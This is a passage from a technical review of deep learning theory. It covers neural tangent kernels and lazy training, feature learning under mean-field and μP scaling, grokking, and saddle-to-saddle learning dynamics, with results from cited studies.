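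How much K varies between random initializations depends on the size of the initial weights as well as the network's width. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, measured this variation over 200 initializations of each of many fully connected networks. When the initial weights were small enough for gradients to vanish as they passed back through the layers, K was nearly the same every time, at any depth. When the weights were large enough for gradients to explode, the variation grew exponentially with the ratio of depth to width, and K also changed a lot during training. However, networks with vanishing gradients quickly become untrainable as they get deeper. Practitioners often initialize near the border between the two cases, where Seleznova and Kutyniok found that the kernel describes average behaviour but random variation can still be significant.

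### Kernels against trained networks

Between 2019 and 2023, several groups tested whether standard image classifiers were in the lazy regime. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) computed K on 25 random CIFAR-10 images before and after training, for several architectures and many widths. K often changed greatly in size, but most of the change was a uniform rescaling, equivalent to a different learning rate. They therefore measured the correlation between K before training and K after it. The correlation was high for wide, simple convolutional networks, and for fully connected networks it rose with width over most of the range, roughly as the theory predicts.

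In Wide ResNets, by contrast, the final kernel resembled the initial one less as width increased. These networks combine batch normalization with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Removing either feature made the correlation between the two kernels almost independent of width. The experiment doesn't contradict the theorems, because it used a standard initialization instead of theirs, but it shows that widening a practical network doesn't always make it lazier.

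Samarin and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, LeNet and AlexNet, alongside their linearized versions and compared their accuracy. They then repeated the comparison with every layer widened by the same factor. The AlexNet runs used images of ten kinds of snake from ImageNet.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, real network | Test accuracy, linearized |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% |
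| LeNet, 60 times wider, MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, 60 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet, ten snake classes | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider, ten snake classes | 57.0% | 39.2% |

At standard width, linearized LeNet did about as well on MNIST as logistic regression on the raw pixels. Part of the CIFAR-10 gap arises because the linearized network can't fit the training data. It has about 60,000 weights but must match ten outputs on each of 50,000 images, and its training accuracy reached only 42.9%. At 60 times the width, its training accuracy was 94.1%, but a gap of 13 percentage points remained on the test images, so lack of capacity explains at most part of the gap. The snakes comparison used only 500 test images and one run per network, but its gap of 18 points is too large to be sampling noise.

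A kernel taken later in training may describe the network better than the initial one. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a ResNet normally for a while, linearized it around its current weights, and continued training the linear version. Linearizing after three or four passes through the data cut the final error at least threefold compared with linearizing at the start. Linearizing after 15% to 45% of the training time was enough to match the fully trained network. The kernel changed fastest in the first few passes, then drifted slowly and steadily. These results suggest that a theory might need a short nonlinear phase followed by a long, nearly linear one.

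Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute this two-phase picture. They extracted kernels throughout a training run and plotted the kernels' test error against time on log-log axes. After about half a pass through the data, the error fell along a nearly straight line until the network had fitted more than 95% of its training examples. They point out that their measurements are compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, and that the apparent slowdown comes from the choice of axes. A kernel taken later in training may be good enough to finish a particular run, but there is no clear point at which the kernel stops improving.

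In their main test, Vyas and colleagues measured how quickly error falls as data grows, because a single accuracy comparison can depend on the size of the dataset. They trained a convolutional network to tell synthetic images of dogs from horses and fitted the test error to n^(−β), where n is the number of training images. The exponent β was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for its infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for its own kernel at initialization. The theory therefore gets the exponent wrong as well as the loss. With a hundred times more data, the network's error would fall to about 24% of its earlier value and the infinite-width kernel's to about 37%.

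The difference remained when the network's width or training setup changed. Networks 16 and 1,024 channels wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Changing the learning rate, removing momentum, or using full-batch gradient descent gave values between 0.262 and 0.333. Kernels taken from networks trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images made fewer errors than the initial kernel, but their exponents were only about 0.10. To match the network's exponent, the kernel has to keep improving as the dataset grows.

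Vyas and colleagues set up these networks so that they would become identical to the kernel at infinite width. Since the kernel does worse, adding width must eventually hurt. When they trained on 1,000 photographs of house numbers, with widths up to 4,096, the network's test error first fell and then rose towards the kernel's as width increased. The equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but nearly all practical networks have far more training examples than width.

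The kernel picture also motivated practical methods. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested them in three areas, starting with optimization. Natural gradient descent chooses its steps according to how they change the network's outputs. It provably converges fast if K has only positive eigenvalues at initialization and the gradients ∇f(x; w) stay nearly constant within a certain distance of the starting weights. On a synthetic problem with 16 examples, a network with one hidden layer met the first condition at a width of about 500 but failed the second at every width tested, up to ten million. A Wide ResNet trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed the second condition by many orders of magnitude, and the gap grew with more data.

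A failed condition removes the theoretical reason to expect fast convergence. The optimizer may still be fast, because the test samples weights in random directions and training may follow a path where the condition holds. The second area was uncertainty. In the kernel regime a network behaves like a Gaussian process, which provides the error bars that some decision-making algorithms rely on. The third was continual learning, where the kernel picture offers an explanation for why large networks forget old tasks less when they learn new ones. Wenger and colleagues conclude that in all three areas the kernel assumptions failed to yield reliable predictions or better algorithms for the networks they tested.

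These experiments used small image classifiers and synthetic problems, so they don't establish how today's language models behave during their main training. In their 2026 review, Simon and colleagues still describe the lack of feature learning as the main defect of linearized networks, though they cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model can be nearly linear.

### Predicting test error from the kernel

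The linear model has one great success. If K is fixed, theorists can predict how well kernel regression will do on new data, including the size of the error. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derive the prediction with little more than linear algebra. They split the kernel into eigenfunctions, uncorrelated functions of the input that each have an eigenvalue λᵢ, and write the target as a sum of these functions with coefficients vᵢ. From n training examples, kernel regression recovers on average a fraction Lᵢ of component i:

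Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

Without regularization, κ is whatever number makes the fractions add up to n. Each training example thus supplies one unit of what Simon, Dickens and colleagues call learnability, and the components compete for it. If the labels contain no noise, the expected squared error on new data is

test error = n / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ²

For example, suppose ten components have eigenvalue 1, a thousand have eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 20 training examples. Then κ is about 0.091, and kernel regression recovers 92% of each large component and 1% of each small one. If the target is one of the large components, the test error is about 1% of the target's mean square. If it is a small one, the error is about 170%, which is worse than always predicting zero. This happens because kernel regression wrongly fits the training examples with a mixture of components that are easier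 to learn.

The rule that the fractions sum to n is exact, but the error formula assumes the kernel's features are Gaussian. The formula agreed well with experiments on synthetic problems and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, both for kernel regression and for trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons. In one experiment, the agreement held for widths as small as 20. The linear model can therefore predict the average test error of fully connected networks of ordinary width on small problems.

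The formula also explains the "deep bootstrap" result, in which networks trained on limited and unlimited data had similar test errors for much of training. In kernel regression, stopping early acts like a penalty on large weights. Early in training, this penalty limits what the model has learned, so extra examples make little difference. Later, the number of examples limits it instead, and the test errors for different dataset sizes separate. Simon, Dickens and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and in kernel regression on MNIST, but because the datasets differ, the match is only in the shape of the curves.

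The formula requires the kernel's eigenvalues, and finding them normally means computing K for a large sample of data. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) avoids this step for kernels that don't change when all the inputs rotate together, such as the NTK of a fully connected network. Its method needs the variance γᵢ of the data along each principal direction and a breakdown of the target into polynomials. The eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to Gaussian data, and each eigenvalue is a product of variances multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

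Suppose the variance is 0.1 along one direction and 0.002 along another, and the coefficients are all 1. A linear function of the first direction has eigenvalue 0.1, a quadratic function of it has 0.1² = 0.01, and a linear function of the second has 0.002. Kernel regression therefore needs fewer examples to learn the quadratic function of the first direction than the linear function of the second.

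Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, then used it to accurately predict learning curves on ImageNet, CIFAR-5m and images of house numbers. Real images are close enough to Gaussian for this purpose. The approximation gets worse on simpler data, such as MNIST and tables of measurements, and fails if the kernel's coefficients decrease too slowly with degree. It doesn't cover convolutional networks, whose kernels depend on how the pixels are arranged.

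### What a fixed kernel leaves out

A kernel that stays constant during training learns some functions more easily than others, and no amount of data changes which ones. Because total learnability is limited, a target with a low eigenvalue takes many examples to learn. One such target is parity, whether a string of d bits contains an odd number of ones. Simon, Dickens and colleagues show that for odd d, any rotation-invariant kernel needs at least 2^(d−1)(1 − √ε) examples to bring the squared error on parity down to ε. For 31 bits and ε = 0.25, that is more than 500 million examples.

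The linear model's main limitation is that it has no feature learning. In a real network, the numbers that hidden layers compute for a given input (its features) change during training, and later layers can build on the improved features. In the lazy limit these changes vanish, so the network only learns new ways to combine the features it had at random initialization. Simon and colleagues note that linearized models therefore tend to overestimate how much data a network needs. The linear model also removes the difficulties of nonconvex optimization. With squared loss, the curvature of the loss is constant, so the model can't describe changes in sharpness during training.

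Some of the fixed kernel's predictions hold in a weaker form outside the lazy regime. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks that learn features, each on a single polynomial, and recorded how long each one took. Polynomials with a larger eigenvalue λ took less time, as the kernel predicts. But the time grew as 1/√λ, whereas the equation dr/dt = −Kr gives 1/λ. A polynomial with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller therefore took about ten times as long to learn, instead of a hundred times.

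The 1/√N scaling rules out feature learning at infinite width, but a different scaling can allow it. Dividing the output of the N-neuron example above by N instead of √N means the weights have to move just as far at every width, and K ends up about 3.2 times its initial size for any N.

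## Infinitely wide networks that learn features

A network with one hidden layer adds up the contributions of N neurons and divides the sum by some power of N. That power determines whether the network becomes lazy as it widens. Suppose training moves every weight by a distance δ, in whichever direction reduces the error. Each neuron's contribution then changes the sum by roughly δ in the same direction, so the sum changes by about Nδ. If the network divides by √N, as in the lazy example, each weight has to move only about 1/√N to change the output by 1, whereas if it divides by N, each weight has to move about 1 at any width.

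When we divide by N in the N-neuron example, training increases the size of the weights from 1 to 2.48 in a neuron with matching signs and reduces it from 1 to 0.40 in a neuron with opposite signs. These changes are the same at every width, but the learning rate has to grow in proportion to N because each weight's gradient now shrinks as 1/N.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, extend this reasoning to almost any model. They ask whether the loss falls a long way before ∇f, the list of the network's fixed features in the linear picture, changes noticeably. With squared loss, training is lazy if

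κ = (initial error) × (size of f's second derivatives) / (size of f's first derivatives)²

is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the numerator by α and the denominator by α². So κ falls as 1/α, provided the initial output stays near zero. For a network with one hidden layer whose summed output is multiplied by s, they prove that κ is at most about 1/√N + 1/(Ns). With s = 1/√N both terms vanish as the network widens. With s = 1/N the second term stays at 1, and nothing forces the network to be lazy.

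### The same network, lazy and rich

The 200-neuron experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce shows both outcomes in a network small enough to draw. The inputs are points in a plane, and the right answers come from a "teacher" network with three neurons, each of which responds to one direction. The "student" network computes

f(x) = (α/200) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

The student's weight vectors gather around the teacher's three directions when α = 0.1 and hardly move when α = 30. These values lie on either side of the standard scalings, since at this width dividing by N corresponds to α = 1 and dividing by √N corresponds to α = √200, or about 14.

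In the original experiment, Chizat and colleagues made the network lazy by enlarging its initial weights. Lazy and non-lazy training both reached almost zero training loss. But with 100-dimensional inputs, test error rose as the initial weights grew, then levelled off at exactly the error of the linearized model.

### A distribution of neurons

When the output is an average over neurons, an infinitely wide network has a fairly simple description. Let φ(x; θ) be the contribution of a neuron with weights θ. Under gradient flow, neuron j moves with velocity −Σᵢ rᵢ∇φ(xᵢ; θⱼ), where rᵢ is the network's error on example i. The other neurons affect this motion only through the errors, and the errors depend only on the average. With infinitely many neurons the average has no randomness left. A theorist can then replace the list of neurons with a distribution ρ, which gives the share of neurons at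 each setting of the weights and evolves as

∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ Σᵢ rᵢ∇φ(xᵢ; θ))

The same kind of equation describes a fluid whose particles all move in a common field. Physicists call this a mean-field description. In the running example, suppose a quarter of the neurons start at each of the four points (±1, ±1). The whole training run can then be described by how these four points move. Two move out to (2.48, 2.48) and (−2.48, −2.48), and the other two move in to (0.40, −0.40) and (−0.40, 0.40).

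The essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits four groups with working out this limit around 2018. One of them, Chizat and Bach, proved that an infinitely wide network of this kind reaches the best possible loss if its initial weights are diverse enough. A finite lazy network can get stuck at a worse loss. For some years, the theory covered only networks with one hidden layer.

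### Scaling a deep network

Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the idea to networks of any depth in 2021. The following version of their core argument ignores the nonlinearity and uses only a hidden layer that multiplies its N inputs h, each of size about 1, by an N × N table of weights W, followed by an output v · h.

1. At initialization the entries of W are random, so the N terms in each sum mostly cancel and add up to about √N times a typical term. Entries of size 1/√N keep the layer's values near 1.
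2. A gradient step changes W by −ηghᵀ, where g lists how fast the loss rises with each of the layer's values. On the same input this changes the values by −ηg(h · h). The terms of h · h are all positive, so it is about N, and the features move by about ηN times the size of g.
3. The entries of g are proportional to the output weights v. The output therefore changes by about ηN(v · v).
4. Suppose the entries of v have size 1/√N. Then v · v is about 1, and η has to shrink as 1/N to stop the output from blowing up. The features move by only 1/√N, which is the lazy outcome.
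5. Suppose instead that the entries of v have size 1/N. Then v · v is about 1/N, and η can stay the same at every width. The output and the features both move by about 1, which is the rich outcome.

The resulting rules are called the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Under plain gradient descent, the same reasoning gives a learning rate proportional to N for the first layer and to 1/N for the last. Optimizers that normalize their gradients need different powers of N. According to Simon and colleagues, every scaling that lets the network learn without exploding leads to one of the two regimes. Engineers use μP to transfer learning rates from small models to large ones.

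Individual weights inside a deep network can still change very little in the rich regime. At a width of 4,096, a hidden weight starts at about 1/64 and changes by about 1/4,096, or 1.6% of its initial size. The features change substantially because thousands of these small changes add up in the same direction.

### Solving for the limit

Scaling rules ensure that the limit exists and that features change during training, but they don't specify which features the network learns. Dynamical mean-field theory, which Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan developed for deep networks in 2022, solves for them. Its unknowns are two tables for each layer. One records how similar the layer's values on example i at time s are to its values on example j at time t, averaged over neurons. The other does the same for the gradients passing back through the layer. Given these tables, the neurons in a layer behave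 like independent draws from a single distribution.

The tables and the neurons' behavior determine each other, so the solution has to be self-consistent. One can find it by guessing the tables, simulating a sample of neurons whose random inputs have the correlations in the tables, averaging over the sample to get new tables, and repeating until the tables stop changing.

This takes a lot of memory and computation. With n examples and T time steps, each table has (nT)² entries. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps that is 10¹² entries, whereas a layer of width 1,000 has a million weights. Drawing the random inputs by standard methods takes on the order of (nT)³ operations, or 10¹⁸. Training a wide network and measuring it usually takes far less computation. The theory is useful because it gives equations for how features develop and makes predictions that experimenters can check on networks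 that could never be simulated by solving those equations.

### How wide is wide enough

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* compared networks of different widths, using the widest one trained as a stand-in for an infinite network. All the networks used μP. A width of about 128 was enough to match the limit for one pass through CIFAR-5m's five million images, and about 512 was close for four passes through ImageNet. One pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, required a width of about 4,000. The language models were transformers, the standard architecture for text, in which "attention" tables set how much each token draws on the others.

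Networks of different widths also had similar internal features, as well as similar losses. On CIFAR-5m, the values entering the neurons of a late layer had a Gaussian distribution at the start of training and a distinctly non-Gaussian one at the end, and this final distribution was almost the same at every width. Attention tables and similarities between examples also converged as width grew. This is good evidence for the mean-field picture, because a lazy network's features would not have changed during training.

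On ImageNet and text, the narrowest networks were the first to leave the common loss curve, so the width needed to match the infinite-width limit grows during training. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes the part of the gap between narrow networks and the limit that comes from variance, the random difference between initializations. A single wide network still outperformed an ensemble of narrow ones, because most of the gap is bias, which averaging does not remove.

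Networks of different widths behaved less alike when they trained repeatedly on the same data. After many passes over 200,000 images, the training loss still differed between the widest networks, although their test results converged. When the researchers randomized half the labels in a smaller dataset, some ensembles of narrow networks did better than ensembles of wide ones.

Theorists often treat finite width as a small correction to the infinite limit. In the lazy version of the running example, the kernel grows by a factor of √(1 + 9/N), which is approximately 1 + 4.5/N. The approximation is accurate for a hundred neurons, where it gives 1.045 instead of 1.044, but not for two, where it gives 3.25 instead of 2.35. In this expansion, feature learning appears as a 1/N correction to a lazy network. Theorists can also expand around the rich limit, and the standard theory predicts that the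 gap in loss shrinks as 1/N there too.

Late in training, the measured gap between finite networks and the infinite-width limit didn't shrink as 1/N, where N is the width. Losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 fitted the formula CN^(−β) + D very well, but β differed between the tasks and was well away from 1. The good fit suggests that the loss approaches a definite limit, D, even though the usual corrections predict the wrong rate. The kernels of trained networks partly explain this. Their eigenvalues hardly depended on width, but in narrower networks more of the target lay along eigenfunctions that are slow to learn.

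Simon and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which a few statistics of the eigenvalue spectrum stabilized quickly as width increased under μP and approximately determined the best hyperparameters. This may be why the best learning rate can stop changing with width while the loss is still improving.

### Two limits of infinite depth

Infinite depth has its own scaling problem. In a network with skip connections, each layer adds to a running total, and these contributions must shrink with depth to keep the total from growing without limit. With 40 layers, contributions of size 1/40 add up to about 0.16 if they are unrelated and 1 if they all point the same way. Contributions of size 1/√40 add up to 1 if they are unrelated and about 6.3 if they are aligned.

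With the 1/depth scaling, the random contributions from initialization fade as layers are added, and the total changes smoothly from layer to layer, as if the layers were small time steps in a differential equation. With the 1/√depth scaling, the randomness remains and the total follows a random walk. According to Simon and colleagues, transformers trained under the two scalings reach qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

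*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) tested the idea that layers act as steps along a smooth path by training shallower students to imitate deep teachers. When all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, the student's layers acted as coarse steps along such a path. When the teacher's layers had independent weights, the student's layers could not do this, even though the average size of their updates still shrank as 1/depth. Finding small, evenly sized updates in a real network therefore doesn't show that it approximates a smooth process.

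### Grokking as a test case

Sometimes a network fits its training data perfectly, does badly on new data for a long time, and then learns to generalize. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered this behaviour and named it grokking. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 113 there are 12,769 possible questions. A network can memorize the answers to some of them or learn the rule that answers them all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay as the time taken to do well on test questions divided by the time taken to fit the training questions.

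Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that grokking occurs when a network starts out lazy, fitting the training data with initial features that suit the task badly, and only later develops features that generalize. Their main example is a one-hidden-layer network learning the square of a single hidden direction in D-dimensional data. The initial kernel strongly favours linear functions and needs on the order of D² examples to learn a quadratic one, while a network that learns features needs only on the order of D. A network that starts lazy should grok when the number of examples is between these two amounts.

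With 50 examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together. During grokking, the test loss rose while the network was fitting the quadratic target with a linear function, and then fell as the weights turned towards the hidden direction. Raising the output multiplier α lengthened the delay before generalization, and lowering it enough removed the delay.

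The same multiplier controlled the delay in modular addition, where Kumar and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on 90% of the 529 questions for p = 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The overall size of the weights (their norm) increased as the network grokked, which is hard to reconcile with the rival theory that attributes grokking to a preference for small weights.

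That theory comes from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). The paper distinguishes two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorizes and one that applies the rule. The training loss rewards confident answers, which require large output scores, while weight decay penalizes large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. If the rule-based circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first, and weight decay then gradually shifts it to the rule-based circuit.

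This account also predicts that memorizing should be more efficient than learning the rule below some critical dataset size. Each extra training example gives the memorizing circuit more to store, so it needs larger weights, while the rule stays the same. Varma and colleagues trained a transformer on all 12,769 questions until it answered perfectly, then continued training it on a small subset. When the subset was smaller than a sharp threshold, the transformer lost the rule and went back to memorizing, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as they had predicted. They also looked for networks that would settle on a mixture of the two circuits when trained on close to the critical amount of data, and at least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy.

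Ungrokking favours the efficiency account wherever there is weight decay, because a transition from lazy to rich training doesn't obviously explain why a network would lose good features it has already learned. But grokking can also happen without weight decay, which favours the lazy-to-rich account. Varma and colleagues accept that their efficiency account is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself have some bias that acts like weight decay. The two accounts are compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines them in a formal analysis in which training quickly reaches the lazy solution, and weight decay then slowly moves the network through other solutions that fit the data, towards one with smaller weights.

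The evidence from transformers is weaker than it first appeared. Kumar and colleagues reported that lowering α to 0.15 removed the delay in a one-layer transformer. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, object that the experiment changed more than laziness. Kumar and colleagues' method multiplies the learning rate by 1/α², which keeps the steps comparable for squared loss and plain gradient descent. But the transformer used AdamW, which already normalizes the size of its gradients. With α = 0.15, the rule makes the learning rate 44 times larger, and in common implementations of AdamW the effective weight decay grows by the same factor. Either change speeds up generalization.

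When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and networks with larger α generalized sooner. They also found that the transformer's features changed throughout training, with no lazy phase at the start. Kumar and colleagues had already noticed that the transformer soon departed from its linear approximation, and called the lazy-to-rich transition a sufficient but not necessary cause of delayed generalization. The objection doesn't apply to their simpler experiments, which used squared loss and plain gradient descent. For those networks, the theory correctly describes the order of events and explains what determines the delay.

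### Whether finite networks approximate infinite ones

The rich limit removes one apparent counterexample to the Discretization Hypothesis, the idea that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones. Finite networks often outperform their infinite-width kernels because they learn features, but infinite networks with the right scaling learn features too. The measurements under μP also fit the hypothesis well when training uses each example only once.

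The main weakness of this evidence is that the length of training stays fixed while width grows. Developers increase both together, and a network trained for longer must be wider to match the limit. Matching it on Wikitext-103, which contains only about 100 million words, already required a width of around 4,000. The Olmo 3 models are not much wider than that, and current language models train on trillions of tokens. Nobody has measured how far the required width grows over such a run, but it would be surprising if today's models stayed close to the fixed-time limit until the end.

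A joint limit of width and data might describe them better, but that is a different limit from infinite width alone, and depth adds another choice of limit. Until theorists settle which limit the hypothesis refers to, a mismatch with one of them can't refute it. The narrow ensembles that did better on noisy labels may be an exception, since they show finite size helping a network that learns features. But they would count against the hypothesis only if they still did better than wide networks equally protected from noise by other means, such as stopping training early.

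## Networks simple enough to solve, and the order in which things are learned

The equations for infinitely wide networks that learn features are hard to solve, but for some idealized networks a line or two of mathematics describes the whole course of training. These networks learn a task in parts, one after another, often in an order we can calculate from the data before training starts. Real networks might follow such an order even if the theory's more detailed predictions don't hold for them.

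### A linear network that learns in steps

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the nonlinear functions between its layers. With two layers it computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. Multiplying the two tables of weights gives a single table that computes the same function, so the second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it does change how the network trains. The output is linear in the input x but not in the weights, because it contains products of weights. The linearized networks of the lazy regime are linear in the weights but generally not in the input.

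Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the two-layer case as follows:

1. Assume whitened inputs, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. With squared loss, training then depends on the data only through the table of correlations between inputs and outputs.
2. Split this table into components by singular value decomposition. Each component links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and has a strength s.
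3. Start from small weights, aligned so that each component has its own direction in the hidden layer. The components then don't interact, and each behaves like the two-weight network f(x) = abx with a target of ab = s.
4. Under gradient flow, da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab). If a and b start equal, their product u = ab obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The product of the two weights grows slowly at first because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both are small. The product then rises faster and levels off at s, tracing an S-shaped curve. A component that starts at u₀ reaches half its final value at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

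Suppose a task has two components, with strengths 4 and 1, and the network starts with both at 0.001. The strong one is half-learned at time 1.04, when the weak one has reached only 0.8% of its final value. The weak one is half-learned at 3.45. The loss therefore falls from about 8.5 to 0.5, stays near 0.5 for a while, and then falls to zero. A fixed kernel can't produce this plateau, because it makes every part of the error shrink exponentially from the start. Here the kernel for each component is a² + b² = 2u, which grows from 0.002 to 8 for the strong one.

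Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree so that items on nearby branches had similar features. They dropped the alignment assumption, started from small random weights, and also trained a network with tanh neurons. Both networks followed the predicted curves reasonably well but learned somewhat later than predicted, partly because unaligned components compete with one another. They warned that the good match for the tanh network probably depended on the problem.

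### From saddle to saddle

The plateaus occur near saddles, points where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. One saddle is where all the weights are zero, and another is where the network has learned the strong component perfectly but the weak one is still at zero. A network with small initial weights starts near the first saddle and later passes close to the second, and it leaves both slowly.

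Smaller initial weights make the steps more distinct. If both components start at 0.000001, the half-learning times move to 1.90 and 6.91, but each rise takes as long as before, so the plateau between them is longer. If they start at 0.1, the times are 0.46 and 1.10, and the weak component is already 22% learned when the strong one is half learned. According to Simon and colleagues, greater depth, stronger minibatch noise and weight decay also strengthen the tendency to learn a few components first.

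Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, relate this behaviour to the lazy and rich regimes. They give the initial weights a variance of 1/N^γ, where N is the width. When γ is below 1, a wide network starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle, and training is lazy. When γ is above 1, it starts close to a saddle. The rich scaling, γ = 1, lies between the two. In one experiment, a four-layer network with small initial weights was trained to reconstruct a table made of three components, and its loss curve had three plateaus. They prove only the move from the first saddle to the second, and the rest of the sequence is a conjecture that the experiments support.

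Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend this account to networks with convolutions, ReLU neurons and attention. They call a solution simple if a network with few units (neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads) could express it. Any point where a narrow network would stop training corresponds to a stopping point, usually a saddle, in a wider network. A network can therefore start using one unit, stop improving for a while, and then start using another.

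Their analysis identifies two causes of the delay between steps. In linear networks, the delay comes from the data, since stronger components grow faster. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, including a simplified form of attention, it comes from the random initialization. For example, suppose each unit of size v grows at a rate of v². If one starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second is still below 0.01.

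The two causes lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Making all the strengths equal removed every plateau but the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in simplified attention. Adding units shortened the plateaus in attention, because the starting sizes were closer together, but hardly affected linear networks. According to the theory, large random initial weights remove the steps, and tanh networks probably don't have them in general, even from small weights.

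The full analysis of the dynamics applies only to two-layer networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deeper networks with ReLU neurons escape the first saddle. Along the best escape direction, one component dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, it is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, so by layer 16 it is at least twice as strong.

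### Solvable networks with nonlinear neurons

The training of a student network that learns from a teacher network's answers to random Gaussian inputs can also be solved. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) describe the student by its overlaps, which measure how closely each of its neurons lines up with each teacher neuron and with the other student neurons. With 784 input dimensions and four neurons in each network, 26 changing overlaps replace 3,136 first-layer weights. They proved that the overlaps follow a fixed set of equations when the number of input dimensions is large, and the solution agreed closely with a single run of SGD. Unlike gradient flow, these equations include the effects of the learning rate and random sampling.

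If the output weights are fixed, the student's error plateaus for a long time while each of its neurons resembles all the teacher's neurons about equally. Then each student neuron specializes in one teacher neuron, and the error drops sharply.

The model also shows that a single idealization, fixing the output weights, can change how a student's size affects its error. With noisy labels, fixed output weights and a small learning rate, the final error of a student with sigmoidal neurons is proportional to L + M/√3, where M is the number of teacher neurons and L is the number of extra student neurons. For a teacher with four neurons, enlarging the student from four neurons to eight multiplies the error by 2.7. When both layers train, the error stays level or falls as the student grows, which is closer to what practitioners see.

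Tracking every overlap becomes impractical when the number of neurons grows along with the number of inputs. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) track the distribution of overlaps instead. Their student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, through small changes shared among all its neurons. Individual neurons specialize much later, after a time that grows roughly as k^r for k neurons, where r is usually 3 or 4 and depends on the nonlinearity. With r = 3, doubling the width makes specialization take seven or eight times as long. It also requires seven or eight times as much data, because each training step uses a new example.

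*Alternating Gradient Flows*, by Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), turns the saddle-to-saddle picture into a procedure for calculating what a two-layer network learns and when. It treats neurons with tiny weights as dormant and the rest as active. Each dormant neuron has a utility, the average product of its output and the network's remaining error. During a plateau, dormant neurons turn towards directions of high utility while staying small. The first to reach a threshold size becomes active. The active neurons then reduce the loss as far as they can, and the dormant neurons' utilities are recalculated from the remaining error.

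Kunin and colleagues applied this to modular addition, the standard task for studying grokking, using neurons that square their input. The square of a sum contains the product of its terms, and multiplying waves lets the network add positions on a circle. They represented the numbers 0 to 19 as shifted copies of a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted loss starts at 6.56 and drops to 1.56, 0.31 and then 0 as the network learns each wave. If the dormant neurons are equally large, halving a wave's strength makes the minimum time before the network learns it eight times longer. The trained network learned the strongest waves first and closely followed the predictions.

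In the usual version of the task, each number has its own separate input. This makes all the waves equally strong, so nothing in the data determines which one is learned first. The network was also trained on every possible question, so the experiment doesn't address the delay between memorizing and generalizing. The proof that the procedure agrees with gradient flow covers only a very simple linear network.

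### What image classifiers learn first

Kalimeris and colleagues, in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), measured how much of a convolutional network's information about the correct answers could be explained by a simpler model's predictions throughout training. Early in training, a linear classifier explained almost all of it. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, shallower convolutional networks did the same later in training, the shallowest first. The network also kept the information it shared with the simpler models after it began to overfit.

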